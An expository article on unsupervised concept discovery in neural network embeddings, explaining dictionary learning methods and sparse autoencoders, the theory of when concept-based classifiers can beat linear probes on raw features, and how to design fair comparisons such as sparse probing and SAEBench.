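# Does Unsupervised Concept Discovery Improve Downstream Classification, and How Can It Be Measured?

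## What does it mean to discover concepts without labels and reuse them in a classifier?

Unsupervised concept discovery methods break the internal activations of a trained neural network into directions meant to stand for concepts, such as "red" or "cube", without using labelled examples of those concepts. They grew out of attempts to explain what networks do. An earlier technique called TCAV could measure how much a concept such as stripes mattered to a network's decision, but a person first had to collect example images of stripes. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argued that people might pick the wrong concepts to ask about, and proposed extracting concepts automatically. A new classifier can also take the discovered concepts as its input instead of the activations. Whether this makes the classifier more accurate and whether the concepts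 explain anything are separate questions.

### Embeddings and linear probes

An image classifier or a language model processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the list at a chosen layer is the input's *embedding* (also called its activations or raw features). The individual numbers rarely mean much on their own, but the embedding's position is meaningful. Images that look alike to a person tend to have embeddings that are close together, at least in the later layers of large image networks, and Ghorbani and colleagues built their method on that fact. A *frozen* network's weights no longer change, so the same input always gives the same embedding.

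A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave these classifiers their name. For an embedding h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which means it scores each class with a learned weighted sum of the embedding's values and then turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, this is logistic regression. Training adjusts only W and b, and Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. Fitting a probe is also a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, which makes the probe a consistent measure. The results depend heavily on which layer is probed. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, their probes misclassified 99 percent of validation images at the input and 31 percent at the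 deepest block they probed.

*Accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 5 images in 100 show a sphere and the rest show a cube, a classifier that always predicts "cube" scores 95 percent. *AUC* avoids this problem because it measures only ranking. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with an AUC of 1 can still have low accuracy if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

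### From images to a comparison

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, use a toy dataset of cubes and spheres that are either red or blue. Red and blue form one *attribute*, a group of concepts that exclude each other, and cube and sphere form another. Suppose a frozen network gives each image an embedding of just four numbers, and suppose the numbers happen to line up with the four concepts. (A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the concepts usually do not line up with them.)

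The researcher computes the embedding of every image and then runs a discovery method on the embeddings alone. Say the method returns four *concept vectors*, which are directions in the embedding space. One of them is (1, 0, 0, 0). A person who looks at the images pointing most strongly in that direction would name it "red", but the naming comes last and the method does not need it. Next, every image receives a *concept score* for each concept. Stein and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the concept vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Here are the scores for two of the four concepts:

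| Image | Embedding | Score for red | Score for cube | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cube | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Red sphere | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Blue cube | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Blue sphere | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *downstream task* is a labelled task that played no part in the discovery. Suppose the task is to pick out the red cubes. A linear classifier on the concept scores can add the scores for red and cube and answer yes above 1, which gets all four images right. A linear probe on the raw embeddings can add the first and third numbers and answer yes above 1.5, which also gets all four right. Discovery didn't improve classification here, as expected when the embedding already separates the concepts this clearly. Any gain on real data has to come from something this toy example lacks.

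Stein and colleagues ran this comparison on real images and texts. They trained a "No concept" classifier directly on the embeddings and compared it with classifiers trained on the concepts from several discovery methods. One of these was their own method, Compositional Concept Extraction, which searches for one attribute at a time.

"Without labels" here means without concept labels. Several image methods process one class at a time, so class labels or the network's own predictions still influence which concepts they find. The frozen network may also have been trained on labelled data.

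### How the methods find concept vectors

Most discovery methods solve the same problem under different rules. Stack the embeddings of many inputs into a matrix A, one row per input. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the usual methods all look for two matrices whose product comes close to A:

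minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²

The columns of V are the concept vectors, and together they form the *dictionary*. Each row of U holds the coefficients for one input, which specify how much of each concept vector to use in reconstructing the input's embedding. These coefficients can serve as concept scores in place of the cosine. The general problem is called dictionary learning, and methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

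Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another (VᵀV = I) and picks the directions along which the embeddings vary most. No other method rebuilds the embeddings better with the same number of vectors. In the toy dataset, if colour changes the embedding more than shape does, the leading component runs from blue at one end to red at the other. If both change it equally, PCA cannot distinguish the colour axis from any diagonal mixture of colour and shape. PCA also misses a concept that every input shares, because that concept does not vary between inputs. Fel and colleagues give the example of dog heads in a set of dog pictures.

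K-means clustering describes each input by only one concept, so each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The concept vector is the centre of the cluster. ACE, a system by Ghorbani and colleagues, uses this method. It first cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then resizes each segment, passes it through the network, clusters the resulting embeddings and discards segments far from their cluster's centre. Segmentation matters because k-means on whole images can miss concepts that the images share. With four clusters on whole images of the coloured shapes, it returns "red cube", "red sphere", "blue cube" and "blue sphere", but no vector for red.

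Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which sits in between, allows no negative numbers in U or V, so it rebuilds an embedding by adding parts that cannot cancel each other. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of images, because the blank filling around ACE's segments can introduce artefacts. The embeddings must also be non-negative, which is true for any layer that ends in a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a new image with embedding a, CRAFT keeps V fixed and finds the coefficients u ≥ 0 that minimise ‖a − Vu‖².

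The 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues puts numbers on these differences. They ran the three methods on a late layer of ResNet-50, with 16,000 images for each of ten classes:

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Sparsity (near 1 means mostly zero coefficients) | Instability across subsets of the data (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
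| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs the embeddings best but gives the least repeatable concepts. The table gives no evidence of how well a classifier would do with any method's concepts.

A good reconstruction does not identify a unique dictionary either. On the toy images, NMF with four vectors can return red, blue, cube and sphere, with each image using two of them, or the four color-shape combinations, with each image using one. Both dictionaries rebuild every embedding with zero error. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) explain in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many dictionaries generally fit the same activations equally well, so reconstruction error cannot show which one is meaningful.

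### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

PCA can return at most as many directions as the embedding has dimensions, but there is reason to think networks store more concepts than that, which is called *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* how this is possible. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Concepts on nearly perpendicular directions interfere a little, since the presence of one looks like a faint presence of others. This does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them appear in any one input. In their small trained networks, five sparse features ended up sharing two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,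 describe a simpler case in which one number stores two features. It is +1 when only the first is present and −1 when only the second is. A ReLU recovers both features except when they occur together and cancel to zero, while a purely linear readout does much worse.

If a layer holds more concepts than dimensions, the dictionary should be wider than the embedding. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns such a dictionary. It is a small network that takes in an embedding x, rewrites it as a long list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds x from that list. The encoder and decoder are

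z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The entries of z are the *latents*, and the columns of D are the concept vectors. The left-hand term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' sizes, weighted by λ, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Most designs hold the concept vectors at length 1 so that the autoencoder cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that the penalty is used because a dataset may span a great many concepts, but a single sentence or image contains very few. They also describe a popular variant, TopK, that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents for each input.

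Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to train sparse autoencoders on language models. They set E to be the transpose of D, so the same direction is used to detect a concept and to reconstruct it. Their dictionaries were modest in size, in one comparison twice as wide as the embedding. Later ones are much larger, and Shi and colleagues cite one with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Researchers choose the width, so it doesn't show how many concepts the model contains.

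To use an SAE for a downstream task, one trains a classifier, called an *SAE probe*, on z instead of x. The sparsity term affects which concepts z contains. On the toy images, a dictionary of red, blue, cube and sphere needs two latents of size 1 for a red cube, a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a vector for each combination needs one latent of size 1.41, a penalty of 1.41λ, so the loss is lower when "red cube" is a single concept. Shi and colleagues describe the same pressure in trained autoencoders, where a narrow latent can take over from a general one in some contexts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that training the same autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed can produce very different concepts.

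### Three claims that run together

When people call discovered concepts good, they may mean that a person can understand the concepts, that the concepts keep the information a task needs, or that they make a classifier more accurate, and each claim needs separate evidence.

Understanding has the longest record of tests. Ghorbani and colleagues showed people six image pieces and asked which did not belong. Participants got 99 percent right for concepts found by ACE and 97 percent for concepts labelled by hand. When asked to name a concept in one word, 56 percent on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues had one language model write a description of each SAE latent and then predict, from the description alone, where the latent would be active. A latent's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.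 SAE latents scored higher on average than PCA components and random directions, though the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. Scores varied a lot between latents. One for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while another, which the model described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

Keeping information is a separate property. Ghorbani and colleagues tested something close to it by showing the network only the parts of an image that belonged to its class's most important concepts. Five concepts restored about 80 percent of the original accuracy, which is a lot for so few concepts but still a loss. Peng and colleagues argue that such a loss is normal for SAEs, since a reconstruction carries less information about the input than the embedding it came from.

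Testing whether concept discovery improves downstream classification requires comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier on the raw embeddings. Readability has to be measured separately, because concepts can be easy to read without helping the classifier, or the reverse. In an early example, *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019), readability rose while accuracy fell slightly. *EDUCE* is a text classifier that picks a short excerpt for each concept, marks the concept present or absent, and predicts the topic from those marks alone. It uses no concept labels, but unlike the frozen pipeline described above, it learns its concepts from the task labels. Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained it with and without an extra loss term that makes the excerpts for different concepts easier to tell apart. On a set of news articles, the term raised the share of excerpts that a separate classifier could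 match to the right concept from 31 to 78 percent, while topic accuracy fell from 88.2 to 87.5 percent. An ordinary network that read the full text without using concepts reached 92.1 percent.

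## How could rewriting an embedding help a classifier at all?

A discovery method computes an input's concept scores from its embedding and nothing else about that input, so the scores contain no information about the input that the embedding lacks. By the data processing inequality, the output t(X) of any fixed function t has at most as much mutual information with a label Y as X has. It is therefore puzzling that a classifier could ever do better on the scores than on the embedding.

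The catch is that mutual information assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited time, someone who has only the encrypted version can work out the plain text, so both versions have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict about the message. Any real reader does far better with the plain text. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set F of allowed predictors:

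I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

Here H_F(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in F can reach with X as input, and H_F(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. (Log loss is −log p, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to the correct label.) If F contains every possible predictor, I_F is ordinary mutual information. If F is smaller, processing X can raise I_F, as decryption does.

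For concept discovery, F is usually the set of linear probes. Rewriting the embedding can help if it lets a linear probe express a rule that it could not express on the original embedding, or if it makes a good rule easier to learn from the available labels.

### Linear scores give a linear probe nothing new

Let h be the embedding and let the columns of V be the concept vectors. If each concept score is the dot product of the embedding with a concept vector, the scores are s = Vᵀh. A linear classifier with weights w on these scores computes

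w·s = w·(Vᵀh) = (Vw)·h

Vw is the sum of the concept vectors, each multiplied by its weight in w. Because Vw does not depend on the input, a linear probe on the raw embedding can use it as its weights. For every input, that probe returns the same number as a linear probe with weights w on the concept scores.

If an embedding is h = (3, 4) and two concept vectors of length 1 are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the concept scores are 5 and 3. A classifier that applies weights 2 and −1 to these scores returns 2·5 − 3 = 7. A probe applied directly to h with weights 2·(0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (0.2, 1.6) returns the same value, 0.2·3 + 1.6·4 = 7.

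Cosine scores also divide by the length of the embedding, which is 5 here, so they come to 1 and 0.6, and the classifier returns 1.4, a fifth of 7. This division can change the answer unless the cut-off is zero. For example, the embedding (0.3, 0.4) points the same way as (3, 4) but is ten times shorter, so the raw probe returns 0.7 for it while the cosine classifier still returns 1.4. With a cut-off of 1, the raw probe separates the two inputs and the cosine classifier doesn't. Scaling every raw embedding to length 1 has the same effect without using any concepts.

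The derivation covers PCA and any other method that scores by dot product. It does not cover k-means, which assigns each input to its nearest centre, or NMF and sparse autoencoders, whose coefficients cannot be negative. Also, not every raw probe can be rewritten as a concept classifier. With ten concept vectors in a 768-dimensional space, Vw always lies in a ten-dimensional subspace of the possible probes, so the concept classifier can express fewer rules than the raw probe.

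If there are as many concept vectors as dimensions and the rewriting is invertible, a classifier trained on the rewritten embedding can express the same rules as one trained on the original. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that training picks the same rule for both if the best fit is unique and there is no penalty on the weights. The two classifiers then make identical predictions on every input, however few labels there were.

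Stein and colleagues argue that compositional concepts can improve performance on downstream tasks because the score for a combination, such as "red sphere", is a weighted sum of the scores for its parts. A linear probe can already compute that sum, apart from the cosine's rescaling, so if compositional concepts raise accuracy, they must do it by making the right sum easier to learn.

### Fewer inputs and a different penalty

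A linear probe on a 768-dimensional embedding has 769 parameters. Given 100 labelled examples, it can usually fit the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. A classifier on ten concept scores has only eleven parameters, so it has much less room to overfit. Ng (2004) notes in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that, for most models that simply minimise training error, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Having fewer parameters doesn't help if the ten scores leave out information the task needs. For instance, if PCA's leading component is colour, a shape classifier given only that component will do no better than chance.

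Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, and rewriting the embedding changes which probes have a low penalty. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a useful direction has small values in the embedding, so a probe needs a weight of 10 on it, which gives a penalty of 100. If the concept score for that direction is ten times larger, a weight of 1 gives the same output with a penalty of 1. Near-duplicate concept vectors in the dictionary also lower the penalty. With two identical vectors, a classifier can split a weight of 1 into two halves, and the penalty falls from 1 to 0.5. If the concept vectors span the space, the smallest penalty for expressing a probe u through the dictionary is uᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹u, which is low in directions where concept vectors are long or crowded together.

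Ng proves that logistic regression with an L2 penalty makes the same predictions after any rotation of the inputs, because rotating the weights along with the inputs preserves both the dot products and the sum of squared weights. PCA that keeps every component is a rotation of the centred data, so it can't help this classifier unless someone also rescales the components.

A different penalty is only useful if it favours directions that matter to the task, and unlabelled data may show which ones those are. A dictionary learned from 100,000 unlabelled images draws on far more data than a probe trained on 50 labelled ones. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out such a gain, because it applies to a given function t and doesn't address how t was found. Suppose the embeddings form two tight clusters, one per class. K-means finds the clusters without labels, and one labelled image from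 each is then enough to classify the rest. But if the clusters follow colour and the task is to classify shape, the cluster assignments discard the shape information the classifier needs.

### Sparse selection when labels are few

The best-developed theory concerns tasks that depend on only a few of many inputs. Ng compared the L2 penalty with the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. If r of n inputs are enough for a good classifier, and the strength of the L1 penalty is chosen on held-out data, the sufficient number of labelled examples grows only with the logarithm of n. It grows at most polynomially with r, with the size of the relevant weights and with the accuracy demanded. Going from 1,000 inputs to 16,000 multiplies the logarithm by only 1.4, so a very wide dictionary need not require many more labelled examples.

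The L2 penalty has no such guarantee. Ng considers all learners whose predictions stay the same when the training and test inputs are rotated together. For each one, he proves there is a task with noise-free labels and only one relevant input among n on which it needs at least on the order of n/ε examples to get its error down to ε. This is a worst case, but the gap was also large in simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input. The L1 classifier's error stayed low up to 1,000 inputs, while the L2 classifier's error quickly approached 50 percent, which is chance.

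The L1 penalty does better because it depends on the choice of axes. A rule that puts a weight of 1 on a single input has an L1 penalty of 1. If the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, the same rule needs two weights of 0.71, and the penalty rises to 1.41. If the rule is spread evenly over 1,000 inputs, the penalty is about 32. The L2 penalty is 1 in all three cases. A raw embedding is usually like the rotated inputs, since its individual numbers don't line up with concepts, so an L1 penalty on it helps little. A good dictionary provides axes on which the rule needs only a few weights.

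Discovery does not automatically avoid the lower bound, though. Ng counts any algorithm that begins with PCA as rotation-invariant, because PCA finds the same components however the data is rotated. The same is true of k-means. Adding an L1 penalty afterwards doesn't change that, so the worst-case bound still applies to the whole pipeline. The pipeline does well only where the directions that matter can be found from the embeddings alone.

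Later work extended the theory to noisy labels. Without noise, ordinary linear regression finds the exact rule once it has about as many examples as inputs. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that with noise, rotation-invariant learners still do worse than simple alternatives even when they have more examples than that. For logistic loss, *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) shows that a simple learner that is not rotation-invariant can reach an excess risk of order s log d / n, where s is now the number of relevant inputs, d is the total number of inputs and n is the number of examples.

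Lachapelle and colleagues apply the same idea to learned representations. They call a representation disentangled when each of its features matches one true factor, such as colour or shape, up to scale, and they compare it with an invertible linear mixture of the same features. Suppose colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, shape is +1 for cube and −1 for sphere, and the mixed features are colour + shape and colour − shape. Recognising colour takes one weight on the disentangled features but two on the mixed ones, because the classifier has to add them. A classifier limited to one mixed feature, such as colour + shape, gets 0 for both the red sphere and the blue cube, so it can label only three of the four kinds of object correctly. A sparsity limit reduces overfitting for both representations, but for the mixed one it may also exclude the correct rule.

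Their simulation compared L1- and L2-penalised regression on both kinds of features. The L1 penalty on disentangled features performed clearly better when only 5 percent of the features mattered and training examples were very scarce. The advantage required all of these conditions together, and the methods converged with more examples. *mini*ImageNet, a standard image benchmark for learning from few examples, has no known true factors to recover. On this benchmark, a sparsity penalty let the classifiers ignore some features, but accuracy at best matched the result without the penalty and fell as the penalty grew stronger.

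Getting disentangled features in the first place is the harder problem. Lachapelle and colleagues give a guarantee, but it requires labels from many tasks (infinitely many, in the theorem). The tasks must also be varied enough that, for each factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others. This variety makes it possible to separate "red" from whatever usually comes with it. Unsupervised discovery has no task labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

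### A nonlinear encoder can express new rules

All the gains described so far come from learning. A nonlinear encoder can also let a linear classifier express a rule that no linear probe on the embedding could. Superposition makes this possible. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stress that a network can represent concepts linearly, with each embedding a weighted sum of concept vectors, even when no linear probe can recover those concepts.

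They illustrate this with three concepts in two dimensions, a case small enough to work by hand. The concept vectors have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each concept's strength ranges from 0 to 1, at most two concepts are active at once, and the task is to say whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5.

| Strengths of concepts 1, 2 and 3 | Embedding | Concept 1 above 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
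| (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | yes |
| (0.6, 1, 0) | (0.1, 0.87) | yes |
| (0.6, 0, 1) | (0.1, −0.87) | yes |
| (0.4, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0) | no |

A linear rule can easily solve the task from the strengths themselves, but not from the embeddings, however much training data it has. In the embeddings, the "no" point lies inside the triangle formed by the three "yes" points, and is their weighted average with weights 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.3125. A linear rule's output at the "no" point is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners, so if all three of those are above the cut-off, the output at the "no" point is too.

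The strengths are still recoverable because the concept vectors cut the plane into three sectors, and the sector an embedding falls in shows which two concepts may be active. The point (0.1, 0.87) lies between concepts 1 and 2. Its height of 0.87 requires concept 2 at full strength, which also moves the point 0.5 to the left, so concept 1 must contribute 0.6 to the right. For an embedding (x, y), the strength of concept 1 is x + |y|/√3, or zero if that is negative, and a linear probe cannot compute the absolute value.

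Nonlinearity in the encoder is not enough by itself. The simplest sparse autoencoder latent for concept 1 takes the embedding's dot product with the concept vector and applies a ReLU. It gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three "yes" inputs and 0.4 for the "no" input, so two "yes" inputs still score below the "no" input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that adding a bias and this kind of activation function to a single probe does not help in general, because it never reverses the order of two inputs. A classifier that combines several latents can reverse that order. ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) equals |y|, so a linear classifier on suitable latents solves the example exactly. A small neural network on the raw embedding could learn the same rule.

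The alternative is to drop the one-pass encoder and use only the dictionary to search for the best sparse code for each input separately. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call for this approach, though the larger problem in their experiments was the poor dictionaries that sparse autoencoders had learned.

### How much room linear reading needs

Whether this matters in a real network depends on how crowded its embeddings are. Let m be the number of concepts, k the number active at once and d the number of dimensions. If we allow any recovery method, results from compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that d of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover the code. The method picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the embedding.

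Reading concepts linearly takes more dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that for m concepts, of which k are active, a dimension d of order k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary. The k² factor comes from interference between concepts. If the leaks from k active concepts into one probe all have the same sign, each must be below ε/k to keep the total error below ε. The number of dimensions needed to fit m directions that close to perpendicular grows with (k/ε)².

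Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery about 20,000. They note that a typical language model embedding, with 4,096 dimensions, lies between the two. But both figures drop the constants in the formulas, so they show how the requirements scale but can't be used to tell whether a particular model has enough dimensions for either kind of recovery.

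The larger figure is also a guarantee for every possible set of 100 active concepts. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee. If the concept vectors point in random directions and the set of active concepts is fixed in advance, linear reading works with high probability once d is of order k log m, because most of the leaks cancel. For the same million concepts, that is about 1,400 dimensions without the constants, but the full bound is about 15,300 for an error under 0.5 on every concept and a 1 percent chance of failure.

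A downstream task often needs only one concept, which is easier still. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap of 1/64. With 100 other concepts active at full strength, their combined interference with one probe is typically about 0.16, well under a cut-off of 0.5. If all the interference had the same sign, it would total 1.6. So a raw linear probe should do well on ordinary inputs even under heavy superposition, but fail on unusual combinations of concepts. However, real concept vectors are not random, and Vompa calls the link to language models speculative.

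### What the theory predicts

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments can check:

- With plenty of labels, a classifier on linear concept scores should at best match a linear probe on the raw embedding. It should fall behind if the dictionary leaves out a direction the task uses.
- Gains from fewer inputs, a different penalty or sparse selection should shrink as labels are added. A gain from a nonlinear encoder can persist.
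- Sparse selection should help on tasks that depend on few concepts, and only with an L1 penalty or a limit on the number of concepts used. Randomly rotating the concept scores before training should remove this gain, while an L2 probe's accuracy stays the same.
- If the benefit comes from scale, rescaling the raw embeddings should produce it as well.
- A nonlinear encoder should help most when many concepts are active at once, particularly in combinations that were rare in training. Given enough labels that include such combinations, a small neural network on the raw embedding should catch up.

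## What makes a comparison with raw features fair?

Suppose a classifier on discovered concepts gets 91 percent of test inputs right and a linear probe on the raw embeddings gets 89 percent. We can attribute the two-point gain to the concepts only if nothing else differed between the classifiers, and usually a lot does. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that the classification results conflict for reasons that can't be separated, because the studies differ in embeddings, selected features, classifier and baseline all at once. They recommend fixing the model, layer, data split, labels and amount of tuning, and varying only the part being tested.

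### What to hold equal

Both classifiers should have access to the same layers, since a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it reads. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose the layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B where probes on raw activations did best, and used SAEs trained on that layer. This avoids a weak baseline, but it could underestimate a concept method that works better at another layer. Choosing the best layer for each classifier separately, using validation data (labelled examples kept out of training and used to make such choices), would avoid both problems.

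Language models add the question of which tokens to use. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model computes an embedding for each one. A probe can read only the last token, or it can pool all of them, for example by taking the mean or the maximum of each number across the text. The same pooling rule can treat the two sides very differently. Take two short texts with two tokens each, and a concept that is present when the first number of the embedding exceeds the second:

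| Text | Token embeddings | Maximum of each raw number | Concept score per token | Maximum concept score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the concept | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Lacks the concept | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The concept score here is ReLU(x − y), as a sparse autoencoder might compute it. Taking the maximum of the scores separates the texts, while taking the maximum of the raw numbers makes them identical, so no classifier could tell them apart afterwards. The raw side needs to pool after it has picked a direction. An attention-pooled probe does this with the score

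Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of xₜ·q over the tokens

Here xₜ is the embedding of token t, v is a learned direction to read, and q is a learned direction that determines which tokens count. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that an earlier positive result for SAE probes may have come from max-pooling the raw features. In their own data, max-pooled SAE probes beat a raw last-token probe on 19.6 percent of datasets. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the raw probe could use attention pooling.

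The two sides also need the same labelled examples. This is easy to get wrong because a concept classifier often uses labels twice, first to select concepts and then to fit weights. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 latents of pure noise, and there are 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The latent that differs most between the classes will have class means about 0.8 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.72 on those 100 examples. If the validation examples were among the 100, this latent will seem to work on them even though it is noise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this with five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the training examples and validates on the remaining fifth, in rotation, and it selects the latents from scratch each time. It also removes test texts that appear in the training data.

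The two methods need not use the same amount of unlabelled data, because using such data is one legitimate way discovery could help. Karvonen and colleagues, whose benchmark comes up below, trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens.

Matching tuning effort is harder than matching labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each type of classifier and adjusted the validation method to the number of labels. With three or fewer examples, they had to choose settings on the training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, fixed the settings in advance for their main results, reasoning that someone with only a few positive examples can't spare any for validation. Their raw and SAE probes both used C = 1, where C is the inverse of the penalty strength. This doesn't make the penalties equal, because the same C penalizes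 inputs with larger values less, and the probes used different types of penalty (L2 for raw activations, L1 for latents). They also published sweeps over other settings, which is the right way to address this problem.

Using L1 on latents and L2 on raw activations is common, and it makes sense if each penalty is the best choice for its input. But finding out whether the concepts or the penalty caused a gain requires trying both penalties on both inputs. Since an SAE encoder is nonlinear, the comparison should also include a nonlinear classifier on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression, logistic regression on PCA components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network as baselines. The PCA baseline is useful when the dictionary is small. If ten concepts beat a full raw probe but ten principal components do equally well, the gain came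 from having fewer inputs.

### Sparse probing

An SAE may have more than a million latents, and most have nothing to do with any given task. Sparse probing keeps only a few. It starts by encoding all the training examples and ranking each latent i by the absolute difference between its class means:

dᵢ = | (1/n₁) Σ zⱼᵢ over positive examples j − (1/n₀) Σ zⱼᵢ over negative examples j |

where zⱼᵢ is the value of latent i on example j, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The next step is to keep the k latents with the largest dᵢ and fit a logistic regression on those alone. The finished probe then classifies test examples that played no part in the ranking or the fitting.

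Tyagi and Heimersheim point out a weakness in this ranking, which is that latents differ in scale. A strong but uninformative latent can outrank a weak but informative one, as in this invented case:

| | Latent A | Latent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size when active | 40 | 1 |
| Active on positive examples | 25% | 90% |
| Active on negative examples | 20% | 10% |
| Difference of class means | 2.0 | 0.8 |
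| Difference after dividing by size when active | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| AUC of the latent alone | 0.525 | 0.90 |

At k = 1, the plain formula picks A, and the probe is barely better than guessing. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the corrected formula, which divides each latent by its average nonzero value before ranking. The correction matters mostly when k is small, because at k = 128 both latents would probably be selected and the logistic regression could give A a weight near zero.

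The number of latents the probe uses, k, changes what the result means. At k = 1, the probe measures whether the dictionary contains a single latent that matches the concept, which is mainly a question of how readable the dictionary is. At k = 128, it measures how well a classifier can do with a moderately large set of latents, none of which needs to match the concept. Only the second comes close to testing whether discovery improves classification. Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 128 for performance and k = 16 for probes that are easier to interpret and might overfit less. The two kinds of result can differ widely. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on the full representation predicted a type of reconstruction error with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the validation tests for the same target. That failure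 at k = 1 doesn't show that the dictionary lost the information, though reporting it alone would suggest so.

Sparse probing is also one of the tests in SAEBench, a suite for comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 200 SAEs, using 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying someone's profession from a short biography or the programming language of a piece of code. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, and they averaged the latents over the tokens of each text. They tested k = 1, 2 and 5 but focused on k = 1, because a single latent per concept is ideal for human interpretation. They call the test diagnostic, in contrast to tests that serve as proxies for a practical use.

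The SAEBench baseline trains the probe on k individual numbers from the raw embedding instead of k SAE latents. It scored 0.65, and all the SAEs did significantly better. Any reasonable dictionary should beat this baseline, because individual embedding numbers rarely correspond to concepts. A linear probe on the whole embedding is a much stronger baseline, so a good SAEBench score is not evidence that SAEs improve on raw features.

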